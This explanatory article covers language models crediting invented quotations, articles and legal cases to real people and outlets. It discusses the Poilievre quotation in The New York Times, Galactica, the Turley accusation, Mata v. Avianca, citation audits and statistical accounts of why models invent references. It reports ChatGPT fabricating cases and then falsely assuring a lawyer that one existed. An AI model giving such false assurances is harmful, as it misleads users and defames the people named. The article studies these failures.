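# False attribution by language models: invented quotations, articles and references credited to real people and news outlets

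## What false attribution is and how it differs from other invented content

False attribution means crediting content to a real person, work or institution that did not produce it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do this when they quote a politician saying something he never said or cite a journal article that does not exist. Researchers usually call such output *hallucination*, their general term for plausible but false model output. The term also covers *ordinary confabulation*, in which a model presents a false statement as fact without naming a source.

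On 14 April 2026 The New York Times published an article that quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's opposition Conservative Party, as calling members of parliament who had changed parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign that night. The article dated the remark to a speech in March. Cyca (2026) recounts in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* that a reader told the reporter the next day that the March speeches contained no such remark. On 1 May the Times replaced it with a passage from an April speech and explained in a note that the earlier words were "an A.I.-generated summary of his views" that the tool had rendered as a quotation. A spokesperson told Cyca's magazine, The Walrus, that the reporter had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool had returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like a transcript.

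*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases at the trade publication Press Gazette, gives both versions. In the invented one, Poilievre demands that defectors resign and stand again at once. In the real one, he wants constituents to be able to petition to remove them. The demands are related but different, so the summary misrepresented his position as well as his wording.

### Content and link

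An attributed claim has two parts. The content is what someone supposedly stated or made, such as a fact, a remark or a book. The link is the assertion that the named source produced it. Each part can be true or false independently of the other, which gives four combinations.

- **True content, true link.** A drug trial finds side effects in 30% of participants, and a later paper cites the trial for that figure.
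- **False content, true link.** The Canadian magazine The Narwhal misstated the size of a new protected area in Nunavut because the official press release had it wrong. Cyca, who edited the story, had credited the error to the right place.
- **True content, false link.** *MuSR*, a test of reasoning in language models, is a real paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, describes a reference to it that leaves out two of its authors, adds a researcher who was not one of them and names the wrong conference.
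- **False content, false link.** The later paper cites the drug trial for 50%. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, use this invented trial to illustrate a numerical error.

False attribution means a false link, whatever the state of the content. The Narwhal's mistake was therefore an error of fact and nothing more.

### Types of false attribution

An *invented work* is an article, book, paper or court case that does not exist but is credited to a real author or outlet. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer printed a summer reading list, compiled by a freelancer with AI, that included made-up books credited to real novelists. Scientific papers also contain invented references. Ansari sorted 100 that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One credits "Nanda, N.", probably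 the researcher Neel Nanda, with a 2023 article on interpretability that he never wrote, though he did publish similar ones that year. Another lists the authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", which identifies nobody in particular, but it falsely credits a real engineering journal with publishing the article. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes how surnames common in a field are recombined into author lists that match no paper, so that every detail looks right until someone checks the combination.

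An *invented quotation* puts quotation marks around words the named person never said or wrote, as in the Poilievre case. An *altered quotation* starts from a real statement and changes the wording. Newspapers did this long before AI. According to the Deseret News, a presidential candidate in 1984 asked, "Isn't the real question, will we be better off?" but was quoted as saying, "The real question is, will we be better off?" In 2026 a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica pasted a blog post into ChatGPT and, by his own account, ended up printing a paraphrase as the blogger's exact words. The difference between altering and inventing is one of degree, but a useful test is whether one can point to the original sentence that was changed. A quotation that summarizes a politician's general views has no such original, so it counts as invented.

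A *wrong source* is real content under the wrong name. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the reference details of 931 papers. They separated "fabricated" details, which have no real source, from "substituted" ones, which belong to some other real work. For example, models confused *Physical Review A* with *Physical Review Letters*. Rao and Callison-Burch read a substituted detail as a sign that the model had fetched the wrong record. That seems right in many cases, but a model working from memory could also confuse journals with similar names.

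In an *unsupported citation*, the source exists but does not support the claim it is cited for. Liu and colleagues divide these into nine types. Some involve a changed number or a reversed finding. Others stretch the source's scope, as when a study of Twitter is cited for a claim about all social media. In another type, the source contains nothing on the subject. One of Ansari's categories combines an invented work with a real identifier. The identifier leads to a different paper by different people, and a hurried reader who clicks the link may take the working page as confirmation that the cited work exists.

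Models also invent speakers. In May 2026 the Danish newspaper Berlingske removed seven paragraphs from an article after an AI tool invented experts and quotes. The tool was meant to summarise expert quotes from an earlier story, but it had not received that story. A quote from an invented expert does not misquote a real person, but if the model gives the expert a post at a real university, it credits the university with an expert and an opinion it never had.

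*Invented web addresses* are similar when they combine a real outlet's domain with a page that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines an invented address as one that fails to open and has no copy, from any date, in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It calls an address that fails to open stale if the archive has a copy, because the page existed and later went offline. Depending on the model, 3% to 13% of the addresses cited were invented by this definition.

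### Forgery by people

All of these errors appear in a model's output without anyone asking for them. In other cases, a person chooses the false byline, and any model that drafts the text is doing what that person asked. In 2025 Wired, Business Insider and other outlets removed articles by a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard, and Wired concluded that its story was an AI fabrication. The Belgian publisher of Elle and Marie Claire ran machine-written articles under the names of journalists who did not exist, and called this a test.

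A single article can contain both deliberate forgery and details the model invented. For example, a forger may choose the byline and leave the model to make up the interviewees. An editor who later finds the article may be unable to tell how much of it the forger planned.

### Differences from ordinary confabulation

An ordinary confabulation gets only a fact wrong, so anyone who checks the fact will find the error. An attributed claim can also credit the wrong source, and a checker can confirm the fact without noticing. For example, someone who looks up *MuSR* by its title will find the paper and may never compare the author list. The fact and the credit are harder to separate in a quotation. People read a quotation from Poilievre mainly to learn what he thinks, and the evidence for that is largely the same as the evidence that he said it.

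Attribution is also easier to check, because a record often exists. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a DOI, the permanent identifier publishers give to articles, either leads to the right paper or does not. According to *MuninAI* (2026), a framework called CiteTracer separates the question of whether a source exists from whether it supports the claim. Only existence can be checked by lookup, and lookup doesn't always settle it. When Rao and Callison-Burch built their answer key, their automatic search returned valid records for 84% of the paper versions they wanted, but only 49% in medicine, where they had to add a second database. Some papers also had a preprint and a published version, each with its own correct details. The Wayback Machine has a similar weakness, because a real page it never copied will count as invented once the page goes offline.

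Deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgement. Two of the researchers who built Liu and colleagues' dataset independently labelled small samples of faulty citations. Their agreement was 0.76 on one sample and 0.63 on the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. That is good agreement by the usual standards, but checking whether a DOI resolves leaves much less room for disagreement.

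Spoken remarks are even harder to check. The Times's note, reproduced by Willison (2026), rules out the word "turncoats" only for the April speech that the article now quotes. A reader could go through a month of speeches, but not everything a politician has said in interviews and at doorsteps. Finding the words would show that the quotation was real, while failing to find them only makes invention more likely. There may be no record of a private interview. When the Toronto editor Nicholas Hune-Brown doubted a freelancer's work in 2025, he had to contact the people quoted, some of whom told him they had never spoken to her.

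A third difference is that false attribution tends to harm the person or outlet it names. Ars Technica's editor apologised to the blogger as well as to readers. Other invented content can also harm the people it names, such as an unsourced false claim that a living person committed a crime. Some false attributions harm hardly anyone, such as a reference that gives a paper's preprint server instead of its conference. The distinguishing feature of false attribution is that the named person or outlet appears to vouch for the content.

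That appearance is supposed to make the content more believable. Ansari suggests that familiar names in a reference lower a reviewer's guard, and notes that three to five experts had reviewed each of the NeurIPS papers. The idea is plausible, but his sample can't be used to test it, because all 100 references got past reviewers and there are no rejected ones to compare them with. He also classed 66 of them as entirely invented, including the authors, so a known author was often unnecessary. A conventional format and a respectable venue may account for much of a reference's credibility.

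### Human errors of attribution

People also misattribute things. Psychologists use the term *source monitoring* for judging where a memory came from. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that much later research uses. Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia article, also titled *Source Monitoring*, explains the framework's central point that a memory usually carries no label for its origin. People infer the origin from the memory's features, such as how much visual detail it has, and this process produces both correct and incorrect attributions. Events they saw tend to leave more detail than events they imagined, but the two overlap, so the inference sometimes fails. For example, after hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, people often remember hearing that he broke it.

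When people can't remember where a claim came from, they may fill the gap with a plausible source. *Source memory for advertisements* describes people who attribute a remembered claim to a left-wing newspaper only because it matches the newspaper's politics. This usually works because sources tend to make characteristic claims, but it fails when a source says something uncharacteristic.

The linguist Adrienne Lehrer checked press reports of the 1984 US presidential debates against tapes and found that 40% of the quotations in national publications were not verbatim, according to the Deseret News. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, by Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, relied on people who had been sources for newspaper stories, and they found factual errors in 48% of American stories and 60% of Swiss ones. The figure for Italy was 52%, and misquotation was among the two most common factual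 errors there, Poynter (2012) reported. Sources care how they come across and may misremember their own words, so Lehrer's tapes are better evidence on wording.

The best figures for science come from medicine. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 "quotations", their term for cited claims rather than verbatim words. The citing text misrepresented its source in 16.9% of cases, and seriously so in 8.0%. The rate did not improve between 1984 and 2022. Rates vary widely between studies and depend on the counting method. Liu and colleagues quote a rate of 25.4% from a 2015 review by Baethge and Jergas, but when Baethge and Jergas recounted that review's 28 studies, allowing for references cited more than once, they got 17.0%.

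These figures count altered quotations and unsupported citations. The researchers compared printed claims with tapes or papers they could consult, so the figures give no baseline for how often people invented a source outright. Some people did invent sources. Jayson Blair left The New York Times in 2003 after regularly inventing details, but that was deliberate fraud rather than a slip of memory.

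### How a language model produces a source

A language model generates text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model generates authors' names, titles and page ranges in the same way as other words. When it is *answering from memory*, this process doesn't include looking up whether an article with those details exists.

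The probabilities come from training. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous amount of text. The model learns many accurate facts this way. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, GPT-5 did not search the web for 49 papers, nearly all of them famous, and still got 85% of the reference details right. The model can also learn errors. Ansari found one of the invented NeurIPS references in the first version of an earlier preprint and suspects that a model learned it there, although an author could equally have copied it by hand.

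In *post-training*, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on sample answers and on scores for the answers it gives. The scoring affects whether the model responds to a question with a confident guess or with *abstention*, where it declines to answer or responds that it can't identify a source.

*Retrieval* means fetching documents and giving them to the model before or while it answers. The model still generates its answer token by token, and it can summarise a speech and put quotation marks around the summary. It can also draw on what it learned in training. With search switched on, the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test got 92.7% of details right for much-cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them too new for the training data. Search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers well, which may explain part of the gap.

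## First cases and first counts, 2022 to 2023

### Galactica

On 15 November 2022, Meta put a language model called Galactica online for anyone to try. Meta had trained it largely on about 48 million scientific papers, and it answered without looking up sources. Silicon Republic reported that, according to Meta, the model could write papers and encyclopedia articles with relevant references.

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, describe how they trained a language model to cite papers. In the training text, they put special markers around each citation, which gave the cited paper's title and an author's surname. If a user's sentence ended with the opening marker, the model would continue with a title and a surname. The team tested the model on 644 machine learning concepts, counting how often it named the paper that introduced each one. The smallest version, with 125 million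 parameters, was right 7.0% of the time, and the largest, with 120 billion, was right 51.9% of the time. The best of three conventional search programs was right 30.9% of the time.

The search programs chose from an index, so even their wrong answers were real papers, but Galactica generated titles token by token and could give the title of a paper that did not exist. A real but irrelevant paper and an invented one counted equally as wrong answers in the accuracy score.

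People who tried the Galactica demonstration soon noticed invented references. Vice reported that it cited real authors for papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, also got references to non-existent papers in his own tests. According to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022), he warned that researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote, and that other papers would then copy those citations.

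Meta took the Galactica demonstration down on 17 November. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, defended Galactica by comparing it to driver assistance in a car, a convenience that does not replace the driver's own thinking. The comparison is weak for references because, unlike a driver who can see the road, a reader can't tell from a reference alone whether the paper exists.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later (VentureBeat, 2023). It had the same weakness and soon had far more users. In January 2023 a contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, discussed with ChatGPT whether tweeting about papers brings them more citations. ChatGPT cited a study that had found 9% more citations and credited it to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. It later said it had made the study up, which the contributor thought turned nonsense into a lie.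 But ChatGPT generated that statement in the same way as the study, so it is poor evidence that ChatGPT knew the study was fake when citing it.

### Newspaper articles that nobody wrote

In April 2023 the British newspaper The Guardian disclosed that ChatGPT had invented articles under its reporters' names. According to MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group*, the first sign came when a researcher found a Guardian article, supposedly a few years old, that the paper could not locate. Staff searched extensively and asked the named reporter before concluding that ChatGPT had made it up. Chris Moran, the paper's head of editorial innovation, wrote that the reporter had found the article's existence believable despite not having written it.

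Few reporters remember everything they have published, so when someone asks about an article they don't recall, they have to judge whether it sounds like their work. A model that has learned a reporter's subjects and a newspaper's style can invent a reference that the reporter finds plausible.

A student later asked the Guardian's archive team for another missing article by a named journalist, and the team found no trace of it. The Guardian could settle the matter from its own records, but an outsider who finds nothing may suspect that the paper deleted the article. Futurism quoted Moran as worrying that invented articles on sensitive subjects could feed conspiracy theories about their removal.

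The case of Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, was more damaging. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, had asked ChatGPT whether sexual harassment by professors was a problem at American law schools, and requested at least five examples with quotes from newspaper articles. In the answer reprinted in Turley (2023), ChatGPT wrote that a former student had accused Turley, whom it placed at Georgetown University, of harassment on a class trip to Alaska. It attributed a quotation about the complaint to a Washington Post article dated 21 March 2018. The accusation was false. The Post had published no such article, and Turley had never taught at Georgetown, taken students to Alaska or faced such an accusation from anyone.

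Futurism described a milder case involving the AI researcher Kate Crawford. A ChatGPT answer to a journalist named her as a leading critic of the podcaster Lex Fridman and included links as evidence, all of which Crawford said were fabricated. Crawford, Turley and the Guardian learned of these inventions because somebody contacted them. Most people who read an invented reference presumably don't contact the person or outlet it names, so such cases give little idea of how common the problem was.

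### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case of 2023 arose from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Mata said that a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused this deadline. His firm's legal database had limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine".

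In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), reconstructs the exchange from the chat history. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the deadline. It discussed the treaty and bankruptcy law in general terms and supported his position, but cited no cases. He then asked it to "provide case law" in support, then for "specific holdings in federal cases", and later typed "show me more cases". ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist. The prompts that Castel quotes all presuppose that supporting cases could be found, just as Volokh's request presupposed five scandals with press coverage.

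Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the court filing on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of them, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had already looked for one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, without success, but the two lawyers submitted ChatGPT's excerpts as if they came from real decisions. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, though he gave conflicting accounts of when. The reply was that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

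On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented decision. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith because they failed to check the cases and made misleading statements after others had questioned them. He did not object to lawyers using reliable AI tools. He called the situation unprecedented, but many similar court filings have followed.

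### How a plausible reference is assembled

Castel also examined the *Varghese* decision piece by piece. ChatGPT had cited it as "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", meaning a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, printed at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter. Many of the parts were real, but they did not belong together:

- China Southern Airlines exists, but the court had no record of any party called Varghese since its electronic filing began in 2010.
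- Two of the three judges named sit on the Eleventh Circuit. The third, Patrick Higginbotham, is a judge of the Fifth.
- The docket number, 18-13694, belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*.
- The place in the Federal Reporter belongs to *J.D. v. Azar*, which a different appeals court decided in 2019.

A model can produce such a combination by choosing each part to suit the text before it. Schwartz's prompts had mentioned an airline, bankruptcy and federal cases. The defendant in a Montreal Convention lawsuit is usually an airline, so an airline's name is a likely continuation. Once the text names the Eleventh Circuit, the names of its judges become likely. A docket number that starts with 18 indicates a case filed in 2018, which suits a decision in 2019, and volume 925 does contain decisions from that year. A model can make all these choices from general patterns, but it must have learned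 the exact number of a particular case from that case, and this case did not exist. This account is inferred from how language models work, since nobody recorded the probabilities that ChatGPT computed.

Longer invented texts were less coherent. The *Varghese* excerpt begins as a claim over one man's death and becomes a complaint by another man, whom an airline had refused to let board an overbooked flight. It also cites a real Supreme Court decision, *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, for a passage that the decision does not contain. Castel called the excerpt's legal analysis "gibberish". A reader who saw only the one-line reference would not have seen these faults.

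A newspaper reference needs fewer parts to look plausible: a reporter's name, a subject the reporter covers, a headline in the paper's usual style and a likely date. The false citation about Turley named a real professor and a newspaper that might well have covered such a complaint. Its date fell five months after the first #MeToo reports, when such stories were frequent. Even the mistake about his employer was plausible, because Georgetown and George Washington are both universities in Washington with law schools.

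### The first counts

Librarians, doctors and other researchers began counting invented references in 2023. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on the same 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the economic effects of Brexit. They asked for at least five scholarly sources per review and got 636 references. They searched for every work in databases, library catalogues and publishers' websites. If a work seemed not to exist, they also browsed the journal issue it should have appeared in.

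A work counted as real if its title and authors roughly matched an existing one. A real article credited to the wrong journal was therefore counted as an error rather than an invention, which makes the rates of invention fairly conservative.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References checked | 222 | 414 |
| Invented, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Invented, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Invented, books | 23% | 8% |
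| Invented, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

Only about 26% of GPT-3.5's references were real and free of substantive errors, compared with about 62% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 also cited nearly twice as many works per review, so the average number of invented references per review fell from 2.9 to 1.8, a less steep drop than in the percentage of references that were invented.

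These details fit the account of how models assemble references. Only 2% of the invented articles named an invented journal. Among references to real works, GPT-3.5 got the volume, issue or page numbers wrong in 34% of articles and chapters, but the authors' names wrong in only 14% of works. A field has few well-known journals and their names recur constantly, whereas a page range may appear in the training text with only one article. One GPT-3.5 review included a warning that its references were samples and did not represent actual sources.

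Walters and Wilder suggest that ChatGPT may try to recognise references and copy them exactly, because they would expect prediction alone to get every reference wrong. But Galactica's largest version correctly named more than 300 of the 644 papers by prediction alone, which counts against their argument.

Audits in medicine gave similar or higher figures. In one that Walters and Wilder describe, Wagner and Ertl-Wagner put 88 radiology questions to ChatGPT and checked the 343 references in its answers. They could not find 64% of the references in PubMed, the main index of medical papers, or on the open web. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that 47% of 115 medical references were invented and that 87% of the real ones contained at least one error. They counted a wrong PubMed number as an error, which may help explain why the 87% error rate is twice what Walters and Wilder found for GPT-3.5.

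Walters and Wilder calculate that 51% of 732 references across six earlier audits were invented. The individual results range from 17% to 94%, and the highest comes from only 18 geography references. Nearly half of the 732 come from the radiology audit, so the combined figure is a rough guide at best.

### What people expected of larger models and of search

Some people expected larger models to solve much of the problem. Taylor and colleagues had found that Galactica's citations became more accurate with every increase in size, and they thought language models would probably become a valuable way to explore the literature. But they did not think size would be enough, and they called for a way to verify what models generate and for retrieval when a task needs very specific knowledge.

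The drop from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4 seemed to support the hope that larger models would invent fewer references, but size may not explain it. OpenAI did not disclose how large GPT-4 was and had also changed how it trained the model. Search can't explain the drop, because neither model was using it. Book chapters showed no improvement, as both models invented 70% of those they cited, although there were only 33 in total. Later models improved further, but *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that ChatGPT-5 still invented 7.13% of 2,736 references in an orthopaedics test.

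Others hoped that search would reduce these errors. Galactica produced an article about the AI researcher Gary Marcus that he judged to be 85% wrong, and he remarked that a decent system could check such information online. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) recalls thinking in late 2022 that retrieval should reduce or even eliminate references to papers that don't exist. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleague Chirag Shah were more sceptical. They had argued in March 2022 that a search system should help people make sense of information in different ways, and that generating an answer was not enough.

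In an early test of search, The Washington Post put the question from the Turley case to Microsoft's Bing, which combined GPT-4 with web search. Bing repeated the false accusation. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it cited a real USA Today column by Turley about how ChatGPT had made the accusation up.

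## Statistical explanations for invented references, 2023 to 2026

One explanation for invented references is that models repeat errors in their training text. This can't explain most of *Varghese*, because ChatGPT combined real names and numbers into a case that no court had decided. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved that a model would generate false statements about some kinds of fact even if all of its training text were true, but they argued that references are mostly not among those kinds.

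### Kalai and Vempala's lower bound

The proof concerns *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. A model that hasn't seen this fact can't infer it, but a model that has learned arithmetic can infer that 572 is less than 120,523. References are arbitrary too, since no rule determines which combinations of title, author and journal exist.

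Kalai and Vempala treat the training text as a random sample of true statements. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next statement from the same source will contain a fact absent from the sample. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates this probability by dividing the number of facts that appear exactly once in the sample by the total number of statements. For example, if half of the birds recorded in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species she has seen only once, the next bird she sees has about an even chance of belonging to a species new to her.

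The proof also depends on a definition of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group the statements that a language model generates with about the same probability. The model is calibrated if the statements in each group appear in real text with that probability on average. Pretraining favours calibration, because correcting a miscalibrated model's probabilities makes it better at predicting text.

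Suppose that half of the statements in fresh text contain facts absent from the training sample. A calibrated model must then generate unseen statements about half of the time. Nothing in its training shows which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false than true. Nearly all of the unseen statements it generates will therefore be false, so its hallucination rate will be close to the missing mass, which here is one half.

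In its simplest form, the bound holds for at least 99% of training samples:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

- **Share seen once** is the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass.
- **Miscalibration** measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that only repeated its training text would generate no falsehoods, but it would be badly calibrated if the missing mass were large.
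- **Facts ÷ possible falsehoods** is tiny for most arbitrary facts. The multiplier of 300 comes from requiring 99% certainty.
- **7/√n** allows for chance in which statements the sample contains, where n is the number of statements. It becomes negligible for large samples.

The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although Kalai and Vempala prove weaker versions that relax this assumption. They describe a well-calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of statements seen once. This model would be useless in practice, but it shows that nobody can prove a much higher bound for calibrated models in general.

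### Two worked examples

Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of the posts about people's lunches contain a fact that appears only once. The table uses this figure for lunches and a much lower one for references. The other numbers are also invented for illustration.

| | Lunches | References |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the training sample | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Facts that appear exactly once | 500,000 | 10,000 |
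| Share seen once | 50% | 1% |
| Subtract miscalibration | 2% | 2% |
| Subtract 300 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Subtract 7 ÷ √1,000,000 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Lower bound | 47.3% | −1.7% |

The model must therefore make up at least 47% of the lunches it describes. A hallucination rate can't be negative, so the bound for references places no limit on the model. Even with perfect calibration, it would be only about 0.3%.

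The share seen once is a share of mentions rather than of works. If half of all papers appear once in the training text and the other half appear 99 times each, the papers that appear once account for only 1% of mentions. The share for references can therefore be low even if many papers are obscure.

### Why references are a special case

Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles", although their paper's title makes it easy to cite as an explanation of invented references, and its introduction mentions non-existent article titles and the fine in the Avianca case. They expect most papers to appear several times in the training text, because authors and institutions want people to find their publications. Even a paper that nobody cites often appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional web pages and in several competing indexes.

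They also prove a separate bound for each type of fact, so having to invent facts about lunches doesn't mean a model has to invent references, even if it learned both from the same text.

This leaves the invented references of 2022 and 2023 unexplained. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible, and that changes to pretraining might correct the problem without post-training. They do not count how often publications appear in a real training set. They also show only that a model could avoid inventing references, so actual models could still invent many.

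### Citation counts and memorisation

If a model could learn a reference from two or three mentions, it would rarely get moderately well-known papers wrong. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) tested how accuracy depends on a paper's prominence. Niimi used Google Scholar citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in the training text, which outsiders usually can't measure.

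Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science. Niimi let the model leave a field blank if it was unsure but told it not to add any explanation. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

On a scale from 0 for an invented paper to 2 for a perfect reference, references with more than the median of 818 citations averaged 1.25 and the rest averaged 0.73. This comparison is partly circular because invented papers have no citations to count, so they fall in the low-citation group. That group must have included some invented papers, since every real paper scored at least 1 and the group's average was below 1.

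Better evidence comes from 81 generated references to real papers. Niimi used a program to score each one's similarity to the correct reference, with 1 meaning identical. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75), by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations.

Niimi also reports two citation thresholds. The first is about 90 citations, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve fitted to the data, where Niimi thinks the model begins to shift from piecing references together to recalling them. Niimi says that above the second, about 1,200 citations, the model reproduces references almost word for word. But the second figure comes from a single paper, the least-cited in a group of near-perfect references, and some papers with far more citations still came out wrong. For example, GPT-4.1 changed the title of "Generative adversarial networks" (19,612 citations)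 to "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi suggests that the model blended the original title with the nearly identical title of another famous paper by the same lead author and the similar titles of several surveys.

Among the 68 partly wrong references, the model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than other details. Co-authors and journal names became more accurate only from about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for very well-known papers. Niimi attributes this to the fact that people often mention titles and first authors in ordinary prose, whereas page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. A paper may therefore appear many times in the training text while its page range appears only a few times.

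The accuracy of the publication year was unrelated to citations. Niimi proposes that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because it specified recent papers and its template used 2023 as the sample year. Niimi prints five faulty references to real papers from 2020 to 2022, and GPT-4.1 dated four of them 2023.

The thresholds come from one model and one subject, and Niimi collected the citation counts in October 2025, more than a year after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Even so, a paper with several hundred citations almost certainly appears in the training text more than once. GPT-4.1 often got the details of such papers wrong, so a reference can evidently appear repeatedly in training text without the model learning it fully.

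### Limited capacity

Kalai and Vempala pointed out that a model with far more parameters than there are articles may still lack room for all the articles' details, because its parameters must also encode everything else it learns. Three papers from 2026 analyze what happens when a model has too little memory.

In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) distinguish between errors on facts missing from the training data and errors on facts that the model saw but stored too roughly. A fact with ten equally likely values takes 3.32 bits to store exactly, so 160 bits can hold about 48 such facts. If a learner must answer questions about 96 of these facts from the same 160 bits, their formula implies that at least 26% of its answers will be wrong, however it stores them. They also taught made-up facts to Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. As the number of facts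 grew, the model made more errors on facts it had been taught. With more trainable parameters, it could learn more facts before its errors increased.

This explains why a model forgets facts, but not why it invents answers rather than leaving them blank. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, explain why a shortage of memory can lead to confident inventions. They assume that the model has seen every fact in training and that all other statements are false. The model must score how likely each statement is to be true.

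Guo and Li prove that, under a standard measure of error, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact the same high score. The model must then also give this score to a fraction of the false statements, and zero to the rest. Each extra bit of memory per fact halves the fraction. With 10 bits per fact, one false statement in 1,024 gets the high score. If there were a million plausible fake references for every real one, nearly a thousand fakes would score as high as the real reference. A stricter cut-off wouldn't help, because any cut-off that rejected these fakes would also reject every real reference.

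Guo and Li then trained a small pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, to distinguish 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, from fake ones with realistic publisher prefixes. The model stored 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates, and results with random numbers were in the same range. Pretraining helped the model learn the task faster but did not measurably improve the trade-off between memory and errors. ISBNs are still a harder test than titles, which a model can partly predict from the subject.

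Large models probably have enough parameters to store a reference for every work. Suppose there are 100 million works and each reference takes 500 bits, for a total of 50 billion bits. Guo and Li's smallest models, trained from scratch on random strings, stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 25 billion parameters would be enough, and many models have more. The limit is how much of a model's capacity goes to references during training.

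Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that general rules and arbitrary facts compete for the same limited capacity. In their experiments, more complex rules could increase the capacity a model needed to tell true arbitrary facts from false ones, though this competition affected larger models less. If the same holds for references, a model gains more from learning which journals cover a subject than from learning one article's page range, because knowing the journals helps it predict thousands of references. This could help explain the real journals and wrong page numbers that Walters and Wilder found.

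### Recent, obscure and deduplicated works

Some works are rare in the training text. Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent publications, such as a paper published the day before the data was collected. Anything published after the collection is missing. These recent works are a small share of all references, but people often ask specifically for recent research, as Niimi did.

Their argument about CVs and indexes also applies better to journal articles than to other works. A local newspaper article may appear only on the newspaper's website, and some court decisions are never cited by a later court. Book chapters often share a catalogue entry with the rest of the book, which might be why GPT-4 invented chapters as often as GPT-3.5 did in Walters and Wilder's small sample, even though it invented far fewer articles.

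Developers also remove duplicates from training data, which Kalai and Vempala mention as one reason that facts can appear only once in a collection covering much of the web. This probably matters little for a well-cited paper, because removing copies of a web page still leaves the reference in the different papers that cite it. It matters more for a work whose only mentions are copies of the same catalogue entry.

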